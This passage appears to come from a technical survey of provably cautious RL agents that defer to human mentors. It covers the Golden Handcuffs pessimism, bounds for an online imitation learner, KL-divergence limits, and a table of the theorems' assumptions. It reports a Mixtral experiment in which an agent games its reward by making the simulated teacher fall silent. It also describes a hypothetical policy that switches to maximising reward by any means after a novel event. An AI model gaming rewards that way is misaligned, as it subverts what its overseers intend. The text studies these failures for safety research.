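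In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) get a similar kind of caution from the agent's beliefs about rewards. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers a reward of −L possible, where L is large. An agent that reliably earns 0.9 can gain at most 0.1 from a new scheme, and if L is 1,000, even a 0.1 percent chance of −L outweighs that gain. Whenever the predicted value falls below a fixed threshold, a safe mentor takes over. Regret against the best of the agent's mentors grows more slowly than time, and the agent's own planning never triggers a simple, checkable event before a mentor has triggered it.

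### Keeping unlikely events unlikely

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents the imitation learner that led Cohen to ask Kosoy about one-in-a-billion errors. Its guarantee is about events instead of rewards. The paper assumes that the demonstrator's true policy is on a countable list, with prior probability w. The demonstrator may choose at random, change over time and make fatal mistakes.

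The imitator ranks the policies by their current probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that policy and all those ranked above it. Its probability of taking an action is the lowest that any kept policy assigns to that action, and it asks for help with the remaining probability. With probability at least 1 − α/w, the true policy is never dropped.

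Let p be the probability that some bad event happens within t rounds if the demonstrator acts the whole time. If the true policy stays in the group, the imitator causes the event with probability at most

t²s / [3 ln(y / ln(1 + y))]³

where s = m(24/w + 12)/α³, m is the number of actions and y is the cube root of t²s/(27p). (More precisely, this bounds the chance that the event happens and the true policy stays in the group.) The environment and the demonstrator must also react to an action in the same way whoever chose it. The same s bounds the expected sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking, over all rounds, so questions become rarer and rarer.

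The bound falls to zero as p does, but extremely slowly. With three actions, two possible policies, an α of 0.01 and only 100 rounds, it falls below 1 only if p is less than about 10⁻⁵²⁸³. The bound is far too pessimistic for the toy problem. The imitator was also tested on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, with about half a million possible policies. Over 20 runs of 32,768 rounds, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left.

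The number of questions depends heavily on w. A commenter on Cohen's post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, described a case with N hypotheses about a person and N dangerous decisions. At each decision, either a different false hypothesis is the only one that counts against the right action, or every false hypothesis supports the same disastrous action. The agent can't tell which without asking, so it may have to ask N times. Cohen agreed that no worst-case bound can be better than this, and said the paper's bound is worse. But Cohen thought the situation far-fetched, because most false hypotheses about a real person would make wrong predictions early on.

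### Why near-optimal performance needs more

The toy problem supports Kosoy's explanation that near-optimal performance requires stronger assumptions than imitation does. The advisor takes the good action in one round out of a hundred. To earn 1 a round, an agent has to take it every round, which is 100 times as often as the advisor does.

Some of an advisor's rare actions may be mistakes, and an agent that took those actions much more often would be far more dangerous than its advisor. The optimality clause ensures that the advisor's behaviour includes something worth doing more often, while the safety clause, or a threshold, ensures that the agent does not make fatal actions more frequent. An imitator needs neither clause because it takes each action about as often as the advisor does.

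Kosoy's idea of comparing the agent with the best policy made up of "good enough" actions lies between the two extremes. So does the pessimistic agent, which may outperform its mentor but isn't guaranteed to. The explanation therefore doesn't show that a designer has to choose one extreme or the other.

### Staying close to a learned model

A natural compromise is to limit how far an agent may depart from a trusted person's policy. In practice, the agent has only a learned model of that policy, and Cohen and colleagues show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an agent can stay close to the model without staying close to the person's policy.

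In the toy problem, an agent that exactly follows its initial prediction of the advisor has zero divergence from that prediction but infinite divergence from the real advisor, because the agent sometimes takes B and the advisor never does.

Cohen and colleagues prove that more training data hardly helps with this problem, even for an ideal Bayesian learner that considers every computable policy and gives shorter programs higher prior probability. For any policy the person might have, there is a second policy that behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then maximises reward by any means. If the second policy's program is 20 bits longer, its prior probability is lower by a factor of about a million. Data from before the event can't change this ratio, because both policies have made the same predictions. When the event happens, the agent can switch permanently to the second policy's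 behaviour, which adds about 14 units of KL divergence in total.

This amount depends on how simply a program can describe the event, the reward and a number that encodes the target value. The simplest events that have not yet happened become more complicated as data accumulate, but more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit.

An experiment with the language model Mixtral shows part of this effect. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a chat and Mixtral wrote the student's, and the agent's reward depended on how positive the student sounded. The agent could diverge from Mixtral's own predictions by a total of at most 20 units per chat. It learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing too, and the scoring model rated silence as neutral. Agents with a limit of 10 units did this less consistently. But even 10 units allow behaviour that Mixtral would produce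 only about once in 22,000 chats, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers fall silent even that often.

The proposed remedy is to measure divergence from the cautious imitator instead. As long as the true policy stays in the imitator's group of policies, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does, so a limit on divergence from the imitator also holds for divergence from the person. The agent has to ask for help when no action fits within the limit.

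The remedy restores safety relative to the person but leaves the agent little room to improve on the person's performance. If the toy agent has learned that A is good and has a limit of 20 units over 10,000 rounds, it can raise the share of A from 1 percent to only about 1.7 percent. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that such limits may hinder superhuman performance and that nobody yet knows how to approximate the cautious imitator efficiently.

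### What the helper must do and what the agent gets

A theorem that allows the helper to make fatal mistakes does not guarantee that the agent is safe. If the toy advisor took B as often as A, every guarantee relative to the advisor would permit an agent that usually ends up in the trap. The advantage of these theorems is that protection weakens more gradually as the helper gets worse. In the toy problem, an imitator's risk rises only about as much as its demonstrator's, whereas under Kosoy's original algorithm even a tiny advisor error rate can remove the protection entirely.

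All of the theorems require an available helper. They show that the agent's questions become rare, but when it asks one, it still has to get an answer before it acts.

| Theorem | May the helper err fatally? | Must the helper sometimes be optimal? | Must the helper be available? | Benchmark | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy, DRL | No | Yes, with probability above ε in every state | Yes, in any round | The best possible policy | Finite MDP, observed rewards, finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth |
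| Plaut and colleagues, survival | Yes, but the guarantee is empty if the mentor is likely to die | No | Yes, in any round | The mentor's chance of survival in the situations the agent meets | Local generalization, known and simple class of policies |
| Plaut and colleagues, reward | Yes, with the same effect | No | Yes, in any round | The mentor's total reward from the same start | The same, with exact distances between states |
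| Cohen and Hutter, pessimism | Yes, and the agent may then repeat the event | No | Yes, in any round | The mentor's value from the agent's current situation, in the limit | Truth on countable lists of worlds and policies, rewards above a positive minimum |
| Ebtekar and Cohen, handcuffs | The mentor should be safe, and events a mentor has caused lose protection | No | Yes, whenever predicted value is low | The best mentor | Real rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that considers −L possible |
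| Cohen and colleagues, imitation | Yes, and the imitator may err too | No | Yes, in any round | The demonstrator's probability of each event | True policy on a countable list, α well below its prior probability |
| Cohen and colleagues, limited divergence | Yes, within the limit | No | Yes, whenever no action fits the limit | Closeness to the demonstrator's policy | The same as for imitation |
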